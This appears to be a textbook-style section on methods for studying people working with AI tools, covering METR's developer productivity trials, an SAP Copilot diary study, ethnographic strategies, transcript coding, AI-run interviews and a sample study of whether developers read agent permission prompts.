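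## Methods for studying people and AI systems together

The six METR employees inside Anthropic could study human review there by sitting beside a reviewer as she works through the week's 50 cases, interviewing her on Friday, or checking the log of how long each case stayed open on her screen. The results might differ. She might remember reading every case, while the log shows that she closed some within seconds. An observer beside her might have noticed that she had already read those cases in another window.

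Every method has a typical error, so researchers have to decide which errors they can live with.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it yields | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Follows someone through the working day, mostly without interrupting | The order of events, interruptions, and work that no procedure mentions | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Contextual inquiry | Watches people do their own work and asks about it as they go | Reasons tied to a particular action | Questions interrupt the work and hint at what matters |
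| Retrospective interview | Asks people afterwards what they did and why | Motives, history and opinions | People tidy up their memories or describe what they usually do |
| Thinking aloud | Asks people to voice their thoughts during a task | What they notice, expect and misunderstand | Talking slows people down and makes them attend to things they would normally skip |
| Diary | Has people note events themselves over days or weeks | Events that no observer could be there for | People skip entries, especially on busy days |
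| Screen recording | Records the screen and labels the activity later | Timing and sequence, which other people can check | The recording misses everything off the screen, including where the person is looking |
| Usage records | Analyses the clicks, settings and times that software stores | Counts across many people | The records contain actions without reasons, and people who stop using the tool disappear from them |
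| Field trial | Randomly assigns people or tasks to conditions during ordinary work | The effect of one change | People drop out or avoid the condition they dislike |

Combining methods helps only if their errors differ. Surveys and interviews both depend on memory, so agreement between them adds little, whereas a screen recording can contradict either. Question wording also matters, because researchers can check the answer to "What did you just approve?", but "What do you usually do when the agent asks for permission?" tends to draw a general rule.

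Some methods are also wrong for a particular question. A developer who is asked to think aloud will probably read out the commands she approves, so researchers can't use thinking aloud to learn whether she normally reads them. The method is much better for learning what she thinks of a command once she has read it.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

A field trial by METR showed that people's impressions of an AI tool can be far from the times they record. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI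 was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The "measured" times also came from the developers, who logged them task by task, with screen recordings as a check. The trial therefore compares two kinds of self-report, the time a developer notes down after a task and her overall impression of what AI did for her. The impression is harder to get right because she has to compare the task with a version of it that she never did. The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI.

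To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They kept 84 hours after removing recordings that were broken, showed cheating or differed from the logged time by more than 20%. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

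The recordings alone could not explain the slowdown. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their projects. The evidence was mixed or missing for ten and went against the other six. Some of the evidence came from developers' notes, but the researchers had often asked pointed questions to follow up their own hunches, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the answers.

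This is a good reason to distrust a developer's claim that AI makes her 20% faster. The trial did not test whether people also misjudge how carefully they review, though that judgement depends on memory too.

Surveys can at least show how such beliefs vary. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with it. Asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, respondents gave a lower median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

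Most people's answers were consistent across questions, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. METR looked closely at the seven people with the most extreme estimates. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### A trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then coding agents had spread, and more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

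In the raw results METR (2026) published in February, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

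Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". Random assignment cannot correct for this because it happens only after a developer has submitted the task.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference this can make. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial includes one task that takes two hours with AI and five that take four. Accurate measurements would then show a saving of only about 8%.

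Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how much of their own time the agent's task had taken.

The first trial had some of the same trouble. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that he had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

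METR has listed several alternative designs, but each has a drawback. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from picking tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same prepared tasks would also prevent this, but it would make the study more like a laboratory experiment. A company that wanted to compare manual with automatic approval would have a similar recruitment problem, since the developers who find permission prompts most annoying would be the least willing to join.

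### A study inside SAP

Researchers can also use several methods at once in one workplace. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) describes a four-day study of 22 employees at SAP, a business software company. On the first and last days, participants did six short prepared tasks in a meeting room, such as fixing a bug or summarising a recorded meeting. Half used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in both sessions, and the others used it only in the second. The researchers recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse, and participants rated the workload after each task.

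Between the sessions, the developers did their normal jobs and kept a paper diary. For each task, they noted the start and end times, how mentally demanding and productive it felt, and whether they had used AI. A wristband recorded their heart activity and other physical signals.

In the sessions, people who used only Copilot's chat or only its suggestions within the code finished the tasks faster and found them less demanding than people without Copilot did. In the diaries, however, developers rated tasks with AI as more demanding than tasks without it.

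Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, sorted the 445 diary tasks into categories. Across all tasks, developers rated those done with AI as more productive and more mentally demanding. But they used AI for 55% of development tasks, such as coding and testing, and for only 8% of meetings and other collaboration, and they rated development tasks as more productive in general. When the researchers compared only development tasks, the difference in productivity was no longer statistically significant. The difference in mental demand remained, at 4.7 with AI and 4.1 without on a seven-point scale.

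Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suspect that checking AI output and switching between tools takes extra effort. Developers may also have turned to AI when a task was hard. The researchers consider this less likely because participants said they mostly used AI for routine work, but the diaries contain no separate measure of difficulty. In the sessions, participants chose how to use Copilot, so those who switched between chat and suggestions and gained nothing from it may have switched because the task was already going badly.

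The study also affected the normal workdays, because the researchers encouraged participants to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day so that the wristband data would cover a long enough period. For privacy, they recorded only the study laptop, so they have no recordings of anyone's real work. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 participants said taking part had changed their view of the tools, and 16 said they would use them differently. One of the researchers worked for SAP, and a joint research programme with the company funded the lead author.

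### Christin's three strategies

Many fieldworkers study systems they cannot inspect, either because a company keeps the workings secret or because the systems are too large and change too often for anyone to follow. *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020) proposes three strategies for studying such systems without access to their workings.

Refraction means studying what changes when software, people and institutions interact. The researcher follows an output through the organisation and notes how each person alters it. The Dutch intelligence officers, for example, edited crime predictions before managers saw them. The researcher needs access to everyone who handles the output, but not to the algorithm's code.

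Researchers can compare similar tools in different places, or different tools in similar places, to find out which features belong to the tool. Christin found foot-dragging in both newsrooms and courts, so it was unlikely to be peculiar to either journalists or judges.

The third strategy, triangulation, uses the algorithm as a research tool. For example, a researcher could show a developer her own approval statistics and ask her to explain them. *The Ethnographer and the Algorithm* connects this strategy with three old problems of fieldwork. The first is saturation, when further interviews turn up nothing new. A researcher may think she has reached it, then learn from a log that everyone she has interviewed works the day shift. The second is positionality, or how the researcher's own position affects what she sees and hears. The third is disengagement, the problem of when and how to leave.

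The three strategies are suited to studying what happened to a model's output after it was produced, but none of them can reveal why the model produced it.

### From a transcript to a finding

Interviews and field notes produce a lot of text, which researchers sort by coding, which here means labeling passages, not programming. Becker and colleagues coded their developers' notes by reading them repeatedly, forming categories as patterns emerged, and regrouping the excerpts until the themes stopped changing.

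Four invented remarks about permission prompts show how the labels develop:

| Remark | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| "By the tenth one I'm just hitting yes." | Doesn't read | Tired of prompts |
| "It's running the tests, it does that all day." | Doesn't read | Recognises the command |
| "I wouldn't know what that flag does anyway." | Doesn't read | Can't judge the command |
| "If it breaks something, I'll roll it back." | Doesn't read | Relies on undoing mistakes |

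In the third round, the researcher compares the second-round labels and finds that people skip reading for reasons that call for different remedies. Fewer prompts might help the tired developer, and a plain-language explanation might help the one who doesn't know the flag, but neither would be much help to the developer who relies on undoing mistakes.

The researcher then searches the transcripts for people who don't fit the label "doesn't read." Another developer might say that she ignores most prompts but stops at any command that deletes files. The label is too crude for her, so the researcher has to check whether the others who were given it also watch for certain words.

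A second coder often labels some of the same passages independently. Since two people will sometimes agree by luck, researchers use a measure that allows for it:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages mentions tiredness, and they agree on 93. If each says yes half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and their score is (0.93 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.86. If each says yes to 95 of the 100, they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, and the same 93 agreements give a score of only 0.26.

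As with the ethnicity labels in Sofia, high agreement doesn't show that the categories make sense. The choice of category can also affect a result. The SAP researchers counted pair programming as collaboration in earlier work and as development in the 2026 paper. The change is defensible, but it puts those tasks in the category where developers used AI most.

### Interviews run by AI models

A language model can interview hundreds of people at once, which would remove one of the main reasons for small samples. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a person or an AI system about how students seek help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. They and the AI system used the same list of questions and could add follow-ups.

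The AI system took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took about 39. The median interview lasted 28 to 29 minutes for both, but the AI system asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. Students wrote 65% more text for the AI system, although their individual answers were somewhat shorter. Some of the extra questions were due to the researchers' settings, since the system used every follow-up it was allowed in 7 of its 20 interviews.

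More text is not necessarily better evidence. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.6 with the AI system and 3.8 with a person. The difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. The coders also rated nearly all the answers in both groups as relevant. They gave the same relevance score 93% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.37 because almost every answer got the top score.

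Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI system skipped a total of 22 questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a person skipped any. Guven and colleagues suggest that students may have felt less awkward refusing a machine, or may have tired of repetitive follow-ups. If people feel less awkward with a machine, they might also be more willing to tell it that they approve things without reading them, but the study did not test this.

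The AI system also malfunctioned on the first day. It repeated questions and in one interview produced long off-topic passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system. They had chosen a small open model they could run on their own computers, which kept confidential answers away from outside companies. A larger model might do better. On the other hand, text chat probably put the human interviewers at a disadvantage, because they could not use tone of voice or build trust. *AInterviewer* (2026) presents the underlying platform and draws on the same experiment, so it does not provide a second result.

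Researchers can also test AI interviewers on simulated people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares such simulations with 15 studies in which five AI interviewers questioned 450 real participants. This comparison is necessary because the simulated patients in the medical chatbot experiment behaved quite differently from real ones. However, the 450 participants came from a platform for AI-led interviews and may have been unusually comfortable with such interviews.

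*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), based on two studies that used an AI interviewer, recommends the method for short, focused, low-risk interviews, with people checking the results. It would suit asking developers which approval settings they use, but not asking a nurse about a patient who died.

An AI interviewer in a chat window also misses what happens around the conversation. In a chat, Pruss would probably have missed the Pennsylvania judge's phone call to a supervisor.

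Models can code interview transcripts as well as collect them, but a large sample can give false confidence because it doesn't remove the model's coding errors. Imagine that a model codes 1,000 interviews for whether the person ignores permission prompts, and that 200 people do. If the model correctly identifies 80% of those 200 and wrongly labels 10% of the other 800, it counts 160 people correctly and 80 by mistake, for a total of 240. With 10,000 interviews at the same error rates, the estimate would still be 24% instead of 20%. To correct it, someone has to code a random sample by hand and measure how often the model is wrong.

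### One design from start to finish

A company with 400 developers wants to know whether they read what they approve. It could come close to finding out by using four methods in sequence, but it can't find out with any single method.

The researcher starts with the usage records, which contain the time between each prompt and the developer's click. At 240 words a minute, an eight-word command takes two seconds to read, so an approval after half a second is good evidence that the developer did not read it in full. A ten-second delay is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been on the phone.

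Only 4% of the commands could do serious damage, so a random sample of 500 approvals would include about 20 of them. The researcher instead draws 250 risky and 250 routine approvals. She finds that 40% of the risky ones and 60% of the routine ones were too fast for reading. To estimate the overall rate, she has to weight the two groups by how common they are:

0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 60% = 59.2%

The records don't show why the approvals are fast, so she next observes 12 developers for two half-days each as they do their own work. She records their screens and asks them not to narrate. She compares their approval times with their own from the month before. If the median rises from one second to three, she knows her presence has changed their behaviour, and roughly by how much.

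Later the same day, the researcher replays a few recorded moments with each developer. She picks them by a rule fixed in advance, such as the two fastest approvals of risky commands, two slow ones and one refusal, so that she doesn't just choose the most dramatic. Before playing a clip, she asks what the developer remembers approving. Then she asks "What was happening here?" rather than "Why didn't you read this?", which would assume the developer hadn't read it.

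Suppose most participants say they have stopped looking at the prompts because risky and routine ones look the same. They may be right, but people can be wrong about their own reasons, and the cause may instead be that there are too many prompts. The researcher therefore runs a field trial with three groups. The first keeps the current prompts. The second gets the same number of prompts, but with risky commands in a different colour. In the third, routine commands run without a prompt, and the prompts for risky commands look the same as before.

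With the developers' general consent, she plants one fake dangerous command in each person's work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counts how many people refuse it. If only the coloured prompts increase refusals, the developers' explanation was probably right. If only showing fewer prompts increases them, the number of prompts matters more. She must also count any harmful commands that the third group's system mistakes for routine ones, since nobody gets a chance to refuse those.

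If 15% of developers normally refuse such a command, she needs about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Three groups would take 360 of the company's 400 developers. A study at a smaller company would have to include other companies, plant several commands per person, or settle for detecting only a very large effect.

### Access, secrecy and delay

That design requires an employer to open its records and let a researcher insert fake commands into people's work. Few employers will agree to this, and those that do may be unusually confident about what the researcher will find. The SAP study drew on two sites of one company, and most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked at Microsoft. Employees may also hesitate to criticise a tool that their employer is promoting.

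A company that supplies data decides what to count and how to group it. Outside researchers can question Anthropic's explanation for the rise in automatic approval, but they can't regroup its records to follow the same people over time.

Confidentiality protects participants but makes findings harder to check. Guven and colleagues released their coders' scores but not the transcripts, which they had promised to keep private. Other researchers can therefore redo the statistics but not the coding.

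Findings also age quickly. The first METR trial collected data from February to June 2025 and appeared in July, which is fast for research. The participant who wrote about the study still warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The second trial, which began that August, pointed towards a speedup. The extended SAP paper came out in July 2026, but Copilot's default model in its controlled sessions was GPT-4o, released in 2024.

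Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting exact models, settings and dates, and by repeating measurements. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show how their answers change and whether their forecasts were right.

### What a small study can establish

A common objection to fieldwork is that nobody can generalise from 17 interviews or one laboratory. Whether this is right depends on whether the claim is about frequency, such as "Most developers skip the agent's reasoning", or about a mechanism, such as "Developers skip the agent's reasoning because they have already split the work into small tasks".

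The objection holds for estimates of how common a habit is. If 12 of 17 people describe a habit, the 95% confidence interval for its share in the wider population runs from about 44% to 90%. That interval assumes a random sample, and people who agree to be interviewed about their work are rarely a random sample.

Small studies are much better at discovering that something happens at all. If a habit affects a share p of people, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants has it is:

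1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A study of 17 people has a 98% chance of finding a habit that one person in five has, but only a 58% chance of finding one that one in twenty has. Not finding a habit is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Up to about 16% of people could have a habit that none of the 17 showed.

A single case can also refute a general rule. In the one-fly run, an agent reached a correct result by an unsound method, so a correct result does not guarantee that the method was sound.

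A claim about a mechanism needs more than one person's explanation, because people can be wrong about their own work, as the METR developers were. The researcher has to check each step, look for people who don't fit, and ideally change one condition to see whether the behaviour changes. Nurses at Duke began reading patients' charts before phoning doctors because the doctors asked questions the nurses could not otherwise answer. If that is why, nurses elsewhere should do the same when they have an unexplained score and a sceptical doctor. They might not if the software lists its reasons or the doctor can see the alert herself.

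A real mechanism may also have only a small effect. Tiredness could slightly lower a reviewer's attention while a badly worded prompt causes most of the errors, and researchers cannot determine from interviews how much each contributes.

Researchers sometimes write that developers "often" or "typically" do something that a handful described, which blurs the distinction between showing that a problem exists and showing how common it is. But a deployer doesn't need to know how common a problem is across an industry before acting on it. Once fieldwork has described how the problem arises, the deployer can look for it among its own reviewers and count how often it occurs.
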